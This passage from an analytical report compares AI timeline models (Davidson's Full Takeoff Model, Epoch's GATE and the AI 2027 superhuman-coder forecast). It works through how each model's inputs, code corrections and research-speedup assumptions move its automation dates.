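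He also ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The median date for full automation was 2043, with a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive before about mid-2029, and the median takeoff was 2.9 years. Biological anchors gives a median of 2053 for the same distribution of compute requirements. AI's help with research accounts for considerably less than the whole ten-year difference. Davidson also attributes the difference to spending and to the possibility that companies could make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer. On his best-guess inputs, the option of longer thinking alone brings full automation forward by about five years.

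This trade-off probably also explains why the AI Futures Project gives 2040 as the model's original date. The run that ends in 2044 appears to leave the trade-off out, and subtracting five years to account for it gives 2039. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports another pair of medians, 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for takeoff.

### Research, chips and the wider economy

The seven years come from three kinds of automated work: software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services, which makes the world richer and lets it buy more chips. Davidson did not publish runs that switch these off one at a time, but he did publish how fast each quantity doubles as full automation approaches, which allows a rough estimate of each one's share. The doubling times are medians across the random runs, in years.

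| Time before full automation | Software | Computing power per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Effective compute is a product, so the growth rates of its factors add up. Between ten years and two years before full automation, the combined growth rate of software, hardware and world output nearly triples. Software accounts for about 36% of the increase, hardware for 37% and world output for 27%. Some of the software and hardware increase comes from larger research budgets rather than from AI. The world output share is probably too high, because in the model AI spreads through the economy without delay.

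On this division, faster software research accounts for little more than a third of the acceleration. Davidson's seven years are therefore not directly comparable with the effect of the research speedup in later models, most of which leave out automated chip design and economic growth. The Full Takeoff Model would show a smaller effect if software research were the only activity automated.

### Sensitivity to the inputs

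Davidson varied each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the rest at their best guesses, and ranked the inputs by how much they changed the length of takeoff. The compute requirement came first and the gap second. The next four all concern research:

- how much effort researchers waste when more of them work in parallel
- the returns to software research (r)
- how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy
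- how far the tasks AI can't yet do hold up research (ρ)

The trade-off between training and thinking time ranked seventh. The list did not include the returns to hardware research, even though hardware contributes about as much to the acceleration as software does.

This ranking is for takeoff length and could differ for dates. The compute requirement has a very large effect on dates. With a median requirement of about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36, the median date for full automation moves from 2043 to 2033, and the median takeoff shrinks from 2.9 to 1.7 years. The assumed rate of software progress also matters. Like Cotra, Davidson assumed that software for training AGI doubles in efficiency only every two and a half years, although most measurements in narrower areas showed a doubling every one to two years. He estimated that assuming faster progress would bring AGI forward by two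 to five years.

This analysis is limited because it changes inputs one at a time. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review that Davidson invited, objects that an input's effect may depend on the values of the others. It recommends averaging over the others' possible values and testing inputs in pairs. In the table of gains above, for example, the value of ρ hardly matters when AI automates few research tasks but is very important when it automates most of them.

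### Disputes about the model's structure

The same reviewer rated three problems as highly severe, including the weak evidence for the size of the gap. The gap is meant to measure the difference between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks for an AI, and the reviewer argued that studying how AI or human ability varies within a single skill says little about that. AI passed the best human Go players before it could do most office work. Several of the estimates are also lower limits, so the largest of them should count for more than their average. Davidson also writes in his January post that comparisons based on brain size treat intelligence as a single scale and ignore that AI may be far better at some tasks than at others. The published report still includes these comparisons and still estimates the gap at 10,000.

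If the reviewer is right that the gap is wider, and the compute requirement doesn't change, takeoff is slower but full automation comes earlier. That result depends partly on how the code spaces the thresholds. Suppose the requirement for full automation rises from 10^36 to 10^39 operations and the 20% threshold stays at 10^32. The code then lowers the 5% threshold more than tenfold, even though nothing about the easy tasks has changed, and investors ramp up spending about two and a half years sooner. Whatever makes the gap wider could also slow research down. For instance, if the later tasks are hard to automate because they depend closely on one another, ρ should be more negative too, and full automation could come later instead.

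The reviewer also objected to treating software as a simple multiplier on compute, citing a comparison between two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. If that trend continued from 10^24 to 10^36 operations, the change in design would be worth about 150 times more than a fixed multiplier implies. A few such changes would bring AGI much closer without any AI doing research. The reviewer also thought that a new technique like chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps before it answers, might be enough to reach AGI within a few years. Davidson put the chance of a large jump in AI progress around the human level at about 6% and added some probability to takeoffs of under a year to account for it.

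Delays in putting AI to use have the opposite effect. The model leaves them out, and the reviewer doubted that a smaller gap could account for them, because growth cannot become explosive if every improvement takes a fixed time to deploy. Davidson agrees that real takeoffs would be about 30% slower than the simulated ones, partly because of such delays. He expects the delays to be short within AI research, where companies don't need to get regulators' approval or persuade customers. That seems right for software, and it again suggests that the economic part of the feedback is the weakest.

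Davidson sets ρ at −0.5 based on what he calls weakly relevant evidence, and nobody has since measured it firmly. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, a later paper, reports that Whitfill and Wu found labour and compute to be substitutes when they counted all the compute used for research, but got a very different result when they used the scale of frontier experiments. If the two are substitutes, plentiful AI researchers could largely make up for scarce chips.

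### The model with current inputs

The AI Futures Project reports that, with updated data, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier than it did in 2023. It attributes the shift to compute and algorithms both improving faster than Davidson expected. It doesn't say how much of the shift comes directly from those improvements and how much comes from AI starting to help with research earlier, but a simple calculation can separate the two.

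Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations will likely be possible by 2030. If software efficiency triples every year from 2020, near the low end of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, it improves about 59,000-fold by 2030. Such a run would then have an effective compute of about 1.2 × 10^34, which is past the threshold for automating half of all tasks. With Davidson's doubling time of two and a half years, software efficiency would improve only sixteenfold, and the same run would fall just short of the threshold for automating 5% of tasks.

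The next table extends this calculation, with training compute growing fourfold a year. The last column assumes that AI's help still makes takeoff two and a half times as fast, as in Davidson's simulation. All the figures in the second row include any AI help already reflected in the measured growth rates.

| Inputs | 20% of tasks | All tasks, without AI's help | All tasks, with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
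| Davidson's best guesses | around 2039 | around 2051 | 2044 |
| Recent growth rates | early 2028 | late 2031 | second half of 2029 |

The result with AI's help agrees with the range given by the AI Futures Project. Faster inputs account for the whole shift. They bring the date without AI's help forward by about 19 years, while the feedback saves a little over two years instead of seven, because there is much less time left to save. If limits on electricity and chip production slow compute growth to one doubling a year after 2030, the date without AI's help slips to mid-2032.

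The compute requirement now looks doubtful. At the same growth rates, the largest training run in 2026 would have an effective compute of about 6 × 10^29, which is below the model's threshold for automating even the first task. The implication that no task can be automated yet is only somewhat too pessimistic for the economy as a whole, since automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth around $500 billion a year. But for AI research, it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. Either AI research is much easier to automate than the model assumes, or the requirement of 10^36 is too high.

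At recent growth rates, each tenfold reduction in the requirement brings full automation forward by about eleven months. Lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 10^33, well within the range Davidson considered, would therefore bring the date forward by nearly three years, more than AI's help does.

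## Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. It links compute to automation much as Davidson's model does, but AI speeds up its own development by making the world richer rather than by taking over research tasks directly. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the equations, and anyone can change the inputs and run the model on a website.

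### From investment to automation

GATE has linked parts for compute, automation and the economy. In the compute part, money buys chips, hardware research and software research. GATE tracks the effective compute of all the world's AI chips and of the largest training run. Better software improves every installed chip, while better hardware benefits only new purchases. The stock of chips loses 30% of its capacity each year, and expanding it quickly is expensive because factories take years to build. With the default settings, raising chip spending from $200 billion to $20 trillion in the first year buys only about four times as much computing power.

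The automation part converts the effective compute of the largest training run, C, into the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 · log(C/A) / log(B/A).

A is the level at which automation starts to rise above its initial 10%, and B is the level at which AI can do every task. The defaults put A at about 4 × 10^30 operations and B at 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase between them automates another 15% of tasks. Letting a model think for longer can make up for a training run about 300 times too small, so a run of 10^34 effective operations is enough for full automation. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations.

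In the economic part, human workers and "digital workers" running on chips produce the world's output. Tasks are complements, so the ones AI can't yet do limit how much the others can add to output. A single planner for the world economy divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research to maximize the representative household's welfare over time. Automation raises output, which pays for more chips and research, and these automate more tasks.

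Erdil and colleagues take the requirement of 10^36.5 from Cotra's biological anchors. She assumed 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 software. The requirement therefore leaves out five years of algorithmic progress, which would lower it about 14-fold at GATE's own rate of 70% a year.

### How research enters

Software efficiency S grows at the rate

θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ,

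where I is the money spent on software research in a year, φ sets how quickly further gains become harder, and θ is a constant chosen to match today's growth. A further factor brings growth down to zero as software approaches a ceiling, by default 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency. Hardware research follows the same equation with different numbers.

The equation doesn't include human or AI labour. Erdil and colleagues chose total spending as the input so that they wouldn't have to track who does the research. Extra money has a weak effect because the default λ is 0.14. Doubling the budget speeds up software research by only 10%, and a hundredfold increase doesn't quite double the speed. The default λ is the product of 0.4, an estimate from computer chess that reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work, and 0.35, an estimate that reflects how much additional research labour more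 money can buy.

If AI could do research, λ should rise, because a company could buy as much research labour as it had chips to run, but GATE keeps λ fixed. A user can set it as high as 1 to imitate automated research, but the higher value then applies from 2025, before AI has automated anything new.

GATE's tasks span the whole economy, and neither the share of them that AI has automated nor compute for experiments enters its research equations. AI contributes to research only by increasing the output from which the planner pays for it. The AI Futures Project instead says that both GATE and Davidson's model split AI research into many tasks, and that the share AI has automated helps determine research effort, along with compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. That description is correct for Davidson's model but not for GATE.

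GATE therefore can't produce the scenario that many short timelines depend on, in which AI rapidly improves its own software while the rest of the economy changes little. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) confirms that software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the user allowed the whole economy to grow at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

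### The date and the published sensitivity results

The AI Futures Project reports that AGI arrives in 2034 under GATE's median parameters. Epoch hasn't published a table of dates under different assumptions. Its launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), comes closest. It reports that even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

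The other published results concern growth and investment, and none includes a date for full automation. With the model's default settings, world output can grow more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho found that much stronger bottlenecks between tasks usually did not prevent a large acceleration. They also ran a version with three frictions: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors think automation might stop at 30% of tasks, and workers can't change tasks. Growth in that version was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

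Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the most important inputs are the training requirement, the width of the range over which automation proceeds, and the returns to research. The documentation still lists a full sensitivity analysis as future work.

### Separating the two loops

Epoch published no date for full automation in its results with weaker research, and no run with software held to an outside trend. The dates below therefore come from a simplified calculation with the documented equations and defaults. It fixes the shares that Epoch's planner would adjust from year to year, with a fifth of world output going to chips and half of all compute to training. Software research receives $500 billion a year, a hundred times its 2025 budget, and hardware efficiency grows 27.5% a year. The calculation treats AI labour on automated tasks as unlimited, which overstates output, and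 holds ordinary capital fixed, which understates it.

This reference run reaches full automation in the spring of 2034, in line with the AI Futures Project's date. It has AI doing about 30% of tasks in mid-2027, which fits Epoch's default growth rate for that year.

| Run | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Reference run | spring 2034 |
| Software spending grows in step with world output | early 2034 |
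| Software improves a steady 70% a year, whatever the spending | autumn 2034 |
| Software spending stays at $5 billion a year | start of 2036 |
| Automation doesn't raise world output | start of 2036 |
| Chip spending starts at $200 billion instead of $22 trillion | 2040 |
| Software triples every year | start of 2032 |
| No software progress at all | 2043 |

In the reference run, the budget for software research is fixed, so the research gets no benefit from automation. Letting the budget grow with output adds the only research feedback that GATE allows, and brings the date forward by about three months. GATE's other loop, spending the gains from automation on more chips, is much stronger. It brings the date forward by almost two years compared with the run without output gains.

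The planner's decision to spend heavily from the start matters more than either loop. If chip spending instead begins at its actual level of about $200 billion and grows in proportion to output, full automation takes six years longer. The heavy early spending isn't feedback, because the planner pays for it out of the existing economy before AI has produced much.

Lowering λ, which sets the returns to software research, has an effect like cutting the budget. If λ were zero, extra money would have no effect, and the date would be the start of 2036, the same as with a constant budget of $5 billion. Every positive λ up to the default gives a date between that and the reference run's. Stronger diminishing returns, set by φ, also have a moderate effect. The default φ is 0.32 in the paper, but the documentation implies a value of 0.11. Using the paper's value delays the date in the reference run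 by about a year.

Making software progress follow an outside trend could move the date of full automation in either direction. If software efficiency grows a steady 70% a year, the date barely changes, because the planner's extra spending in GATE only just offsets diminishing returns. If efficiency instead triples every year, which is still a low estimate of its recent growth, full automation comes more than two years earlier. GATE's assumptions about software are pessimistic by that standard, which offsets some of its optimism about investment.

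The strength of the bottlenecks between tasks affects the date by changing how much automation adds to output. Even if automation added nothing, the delay would be under two years, as long as the planner kept investing the same share. The compute requirement matters more. At 10^33 operations, the bottom of Epoch's range, the same calculation gives 2028. Counting algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025 gives a date around 2032.

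### The planner's early spending

The planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of world output by Epoch's figures. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year and AI could take over much of their work, so bringing full automation forward even slightly justifies an enormous upfront investment. The planner is also certain that enough compute will automate every task, and it faces no risk of competitors copying its research.

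Relaxing the last of these assumptions changes surprisingly little. Cutting the perceived returns to research tenfold hardly affects investment in 2025, which is consistent with the weak role of research in the model's equations. Adding a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks lowers AI investment to about 15% of world output, which is still many times the actual level.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, but allow that GATE may be missing something investors can see. The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the gap. The same default run has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode reviewing the paper, the hosts also found this figure hard to believe. Investors who doubt that automation will raise growth so quickly have good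 reason to spend less than the planner does.

Several omissions probably make GATE's projections too fast. The model assumes that AI can replace people in physical work without robots, and it leaves out limits on training data, the time businesses take to adopt new technology, and market power. In the other direction, it leaves out productivity growth outside AI, including any that might come from AI doing research in other fields. Epoch warns in the documentation that GATE's results are not its forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

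The model's complexity also causes problems. About a year after the release, Epoch AI described GATE as having more than forty parameters, a clunky solution method and add-ons that can make it unstable. Epoch gave this description as part of a test of whether an AI could rebuild the model's website, not as part of a revised forecast.

### Broad automation or automated research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work. American labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and the essay attributes around 0.4 percentage points of that to private and public research combined. Capital accumulation accounted for about half of the growth. American employers spend about twenty times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so automating all work should add far more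 output than automating research.

The essay's discussion of experiments is more relevant to AI timelines. Epoch thinks a self-sustaining software acceleration would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. But research also needs compute for experiments, which has grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as software efficiency. The similar growth rates suggest that compute contributes to software progress, but they don't show how well extra researchers could make up for a shortage of compute.

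The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Epoch cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If labour and compute have equal weight in AI research and the same elasticity applies, unlimited AI researchers with today's chips could speed up research by a factor of at most

2^(0.7/0.3) ≈ 5.

This limit would not exist if the elasticity were 1 or above. Epoch acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research and that manufacturing is only a rough guide.

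The essay also argues that AI will automate many ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research. Its main example is medical science, where Epoch judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only 6 of 14 typical tasks. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. This example is weak evidence about AI research, which is mostly done on computers. Anthropic's figures on AI-written code also suggest that parts of AI research are among the easier kinds of work to automate. Full automation could still come late if choosing and interpreting experiments remain hard, but partial automation can already speed up the research.

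The figures on economic growth also don't show how much automating AI research would change the date when AI can do all work, because an activity's share of the economy is a poor guide to its effect on that date. AI software research cost about $5 billion in 2025 by GATE's estimate, less than 0.01% of world output. Automating it would save very little money but could bring the automation of everything else forward by years.

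GATE is not independent evidence that broad automation matters more. Reinvestment dominates in the model because its research equations leave out AI labour and give extra money little effect. In Davidson's model, which includes AI labour, software research accounts for a little over a third of the acceleration. The disagreement is about how far experiment compute limits AI researchers, which GATE doesn't model.

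## AI 2027's forecast of the superhuman coder

The timelines forecast behind AI 2027 leaves out the economy and centres on AI researchers, which are absent from GATE's research equations. Lifland and Jurkovic published it in April 2025 with FutureSearch, a forecasting company. They forecast when a leading AI company will first have a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that does all of the company's coding as well as its best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

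The full definition of a superhuman coder (SC) requires that the company be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, using 5% of its compute. Each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not choosing them, so people could still be directing the research when SC arrives.

Lifland and Jurkovic use two methods. The first, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend until AI can do long enough tasks. The second, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI masters a set of research-engineering tasks and adds the time needed to go from there to real work at an AI company. In both methods, AI speeds up research along the way. Each forecaster also gave an overall date that allows for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. The table shows medians and 80% intervals.

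| Forecaster | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | August 2027 (2025 to 2039) | December 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In the AI 2027 scenario, SC arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of the overall medians. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) explains that 2027 was the single most likely year when the scenario came out. The distributions have long tails toward later dates, which push the medians past the most likely year.

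### Extending the time horizon

The first method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in early 2025 had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The forecasters then estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, how fast horizons double, and whether the doublings will speed up.

Lifland thinks a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured against the best engineers. METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, and the people METR timed were slower than a company's own staff, so Lifland raises the requirement to ten years on METR's scale. Lifland's 80% interval runs from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic sets the requirement at only six weeks, because AI with a one-month horizon might already automate much of the research process with a little help from colleagues.

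Both forecasters use a median doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019–2025, about three and a half months for the period since 2024, and two and a half months on another coding benchmark. Lifland gives a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. These probabilities describe growth before AI speeds up any research. The forecasters call the case where doublings get faster superexponential. It reflects a belief that longer horizons are easier to double, which is separate from the effect of AI speeding up research.

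Lifland and Jurkovic then add four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtract 1.2 months because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

Lifland's medians are enough to work out a date by hand. Ten work-years is 20,000 hours, so the number of doublings is

log₂(20,000 / 0.25) ≈ 16.3.

At 4.5 months each, they take 73 months. With the two adjustments the wait is 76 months, and counting from April 2025, SC arrives in the summer of 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take only

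4.5 · (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1 ≈ 37 months,

and SC arrives in the summer of 2028. AI contributes nothing to research in either calculation, so these are the dates with the speedup removed.

The required horizon has a large effect on the forecast only when growth is exponential. Jurkovic's required horizon of six weeks is about ten doublings away instead of sixteen. Using it makes the exponential date more than two years earlier, in the spring of 2029, but the superexponential date less than eight months earlier, at the end of 2027.

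### The speedup on the way to SC

Lifland and Jurkovic both put the research speedup at a factor of about 1.1 in early 2025. Lifland estimates that it will be 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives (80% interval 2.5 to 40), and Jurkovic estimates 5.5 (2 to 20). The speedup grows exponentially as AI gets closer to the superhuman coder. It applies only to software, which makes up half of AI progress in the model.

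The model also assumes that progress from other sources will slow if the superhuman coder takes too long to arrive. From about 2028, slower growth in the number of human researchers halves their contribution to software progress. From 2029, compute grows half as fast, because companies can no longer raise their investment at the same rate.

The dates in the next table are derived from Lifland's medians, not from runs of the published model. They assume that the two slowdowns begin at the start of 2028 and the start of 2029. The last two rows have the same speedup at SC but differ in how quickly it rises to that level. Lifland intended the slower rise, but the published code used the faster one by mistake.

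| Research speedup | Exponential, steady inputs | Exponential, inputs slow | Superexponential, inputs slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | summer 2031 | autumn 2034 | autumn 2028 |
| Frozen at 1.1 | spring 2031 | early 2034 | summer 2028 |
| Rises to 8.5, intended path | spring 2029 | start of 2030 | spring 2027 |
| Rises to 8.5, path in the code | summer 2028 | autumn 2028 | end of 2026 |

On the intended path, removing AI's speedup of AI research delays the superhuman coder by a little over two years if staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, and by nearly five if their growth slows. The delay is longer in the second case because, without AI's help, the forecast extends further into the years of slower growth. In the superexponential case, the superhuman coder arrives before most of the slowdown, so removing the speedup delays it by only about a year and a half.

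Freezing the speedup at 1.1 gives almost the same dates as removing it. The early dates therefore depend on AI becoming much better at research than it was in early 2025.

The exact speedup at SC affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. With exponential growth, steady inputs and the intended path, SC arrives in spring 2030 if the final speedup is 2.5 and in spring 2028 if it is 40, so a sixteenfold difference in speedup moves the date by two years. Varying the doubling time across Lifland's range of 2.5 to 9 months moves the same date by almost six years.

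### Two corrections to the speedup

The mistake in the code affected the modeled speedup between 2025 and SC. Lifland wanted the extra speed from AI, m − 1, to grow exponentially, on the intuition that going from a 10% speedup to 20% is about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The code applied exponential growth to m itself, which put the speedup halfway to SC at 3.06 instead of 1.87. In the calculation above, the error makes a difference of about ten months with exponential growth and steady inputs, and about five with superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project reran the full simulation and found that fixing the error moved the time-horizon method's median by nine months. It credits the discovery to titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who published a long critique of the model in June 2025.

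Lifland had already made a larger correction in May 2025, because the original model ignored diminishing returns to research. The updated version follows Davidson and assumes that software makes the same amount of progress each time the total research effort to date doubles. It models human labour, compute and AI's contribution separately, then combines them into research effort.

This change alone delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon method and by 8 months in benchmarks and gaps. Several smaller changes came with it:

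| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth can begin partway | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
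| New forecast of labour growth | no change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of compute growth | no change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The individual effects come from separate simulations and don't add up exactly. Together, the changes moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029, and in benchmarks and gaps from December 2028 to March 2030. The code still contained the interpolation error. With that fixed too, the AI Futures Project gives a median of November 2029 for the time-horizon method, more than two years later than the original. The chance of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

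About 22 of the 27 months of delay come from accounting for diminishing returns and fixing the interpolation error. These corrections change how AI's help enters the model and don't concern how good AI will be at coding. The AI Futures Project has since replaced both methods with a model that puts full coding automation three to five years later, in significant part because it assumes smaller speedups along the way.

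### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gives more weight to the second method because it explicitly models the differences between benchmarks and real work, instead of accounting for them all by requiring a longer horizon. The method starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering tasks, such as making code run faster or fine-tuning a small model. Lifland and Jurkovic use five of its seven tasks.

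The median human scores 0.66 on RE-Bench's tasks in eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic count RE-Bench as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they think the best human could average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reaches 1.5 in 2026. The simulation uses a range of dates that each forecaster chose partly by judgement, rather than the curve itself. The middle of Lifland's range is late 2026.

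The method then lists, as milestones, the abilities an AI would still lack. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the AI has to reach them in order. The forecasters estimated how long each would take at the 2024 pace of AI progress, before any additional speedup. The table gives their median estimates in months.

| What AI must learn to do after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
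|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from vague instructions without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialise in the company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
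| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The research speedup shortens all of these steps. If it rises from about 1.17 at saturation to 8.5 at SC along the path in the original code, Lifland's 42.5 months shrink to about 22 calendar months. Counting from late 2026, SC arrives in the summer of 2028. The simulation's median is a few months later, in December 2028, partly because the sum of several quantities with long upper tails has a median above the sum of their medians.

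With the speedup removed, the same steps end in the spring of 2030 if staff and chips keep growing at the old rate. If that growth slows as the model assumes, the steps end in early 2032, about three and a half years later than with the speedup. Two readers compared simulations of the original method with and without the speedup. One found a median of March 2031 without it, and the other found a delay of four years.

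Some of the estimates behind the table are rough. Lifland estimated the cost and speed step from two records of how fast AI gets cheaper, but later found a mistake in the reasoning. With the mistake corrected, the records imply 0.7 and 1.9 years (about 8 and 23 months), both longer than the 6.9 months in the table. The AI Futures Project also agrees with titotal that the RE-Bench stage added little to the forecast, and says it was included because of time pressure.

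### FutureSearch's later date

FutureSearch used the same framework and roughly the same date for saturating RE-Bench, but its median forecast for the superhuman coder was January 2032. In FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027* (2025), Schwarz attributes the difference to four of the steps after saturation.

The largest disagreement is about work without ready-made feedback. RE-Bench lets an AI check its score at any time, and agents did so about ten times as often as human experts. Companies also train models on feedback from people, other models or automatic tests. Schwarz argues that for a project that takes a person six months, producing training examples or checking the results could also take months, so it is hard to see how companies could develop the ability to do such projects much faster than that. Lifland expected that an AI able to complete very long projects would already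 have learned to cope with poor feedback.

Lifland also assumed that the size of codebase AI can handle grows exponentially at a steady rate. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of task from a small edit. Training AI for it might require artificial examples, which would be slow to get right.

FutureSearch also expected the cost per token to fall about tenfold a year. Lifland and Jurkovic used a figure of about fiftyfold, and expected models to need far fewer tokens for the same task. The main worry among the unlisted difficulties was teamwork among agents. Even when people have chosen the project, a group of agents must decide which approach to try first, divide the work and combine the results.

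FutureSearch added almost two more years for factors outside the model, which gave a median of November 2033. Schwarz's reasons include government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, setbacks at the leading companies, and the possibility that these companies will not make SC their main goal.

FutureSearch's later date still relies on AI's help. At the 2024 pace, its 74.6 months of work would end in early 2033, about a year after its median. If the same slowdown in staff and chips also applies, the work would last until 2037 without AI's help.

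Evidence since then supports FutureSearch's concern about feedback more than its estimate for codebases. Benchmark scores have risen quickly on tasks that a computer can check, but when models designed evaluations in November 2026, METR's staff found none of them useful. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so large codebases have been less of an obstacle, at least for routine work. Neither observation can be converted into a number of months, so the disagreement over the date remains open.

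### Which assumption moves the forecast more

In the time-horizon method, research feedback and superexponential growth both make horizons grow faster and faster. With Lifland's medians and the published code, either one alone cuts the time until the superhuman coder almost exactly in half, and both together cut it to about a quarter.

Lifland's May 2025 update includes charts of the forecast without the research speedup, without superexponential growth, and without either. Lifland gives no medians for these runs in the text, and writes only that superexponential growth matters much more in the time-horizon method than in the benchmarks-and-gaps method, while the research speedup is important in both.

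The numbers in the table come from a rough calculation with the original time-horizon parameters. It draws the required horizon, the doubling time and the cost adjustment independently from Lifland's ranges, and sets the speedup at SC to 8.5. Where the calculation removes superexponential growth, it reassigns that scenario's 45% probability to exponential growth. Each cell gives the median date for SC and the chance of SC by the end of 2027.

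| Assumptions | With the path in the original code | With the intended path |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup and superexponential growth | late 2027, 52% | autumn 2028, 39% |
| Speedup only | early 2029, 33% | summer 2030, 22% |
| Superexponential growth only | mid-2032, 18% | mid-2032, 18% |
| Neither | early 2036, 7% | early 2036, 7% |

The top left cell is close to the full simulation's results, which were a median of August 2027 and a chance of about 55%. The calculation leaves out the diminishing returns that Lifland added in May. Including them would lower the figures in the first two rows and reduce the apparent effect of the speedup.

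On the intended path, removing the research speedup delays the median by between three and four years, while removing superexponential growth delays it by about two. Most of the difference comes from the slowdown in staff and chips. Without the speedup, more than four fifths of the runs have not reached SC when the slowdown begins in 2028, and from 2029 progress runs at half its old pace. If the inputs kept growing steadily, removing the speedup would delay the median by less than two years.

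On the intended path, the two assumptions matter almost equally for the chance of SC by the end of 2027. Removing the speedup lowers the chance from 39% to 18%, and removing superexponential growth lowers it to 22%. A run that reaches SC this early needs fast progress from the start, which either assumption can provide. With both removed, a run needs an unusually short doubling time or a low required horizon to reach SC by then. Removing superexponential growth from the May version also lowers the chance significantly, though it stays above 10%.

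The date in the AI 2027 scenario therefore depends on two assumptions about acceleration. A reader who rejects only one of them can still think a superhuman coder is possible by 2027, but no longer likely.

### The dispute over superexponential horizons

Titotal's main objection to the model is that Lifland and Jurkovic gave the superexponential curve far too much weight. The critique argues that the curve had little theoretical justification and that many other curves fit METR's past measurements about equally well. The AI Futures Project concedes that its reasoning was underdeveloped in April 2025, but it now thinks that superexponential growth deserved a weight of more than 45%.

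One of its arguments is METR's point that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. It is not obvious that even a very capable AI would have an infinite 80% horizon. Its success rate could keep falling slowly as tasks got longer and eventually drop below 80%. The AI Futures Project considers this less likely, and illustrates why with human coders sped up a hundredfold. Such coders could make a hundred attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If they can recognise success and each attempt has just a 2% chance, they succeed with probability

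1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The argument supports the claim that time horizons will eventually grow faster, but it doesn't show that this will start before the superhuman coder arrives. Horizons could double at a constant rate until they reached ten years and accelerate only afterwards. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is conceivable but thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely.

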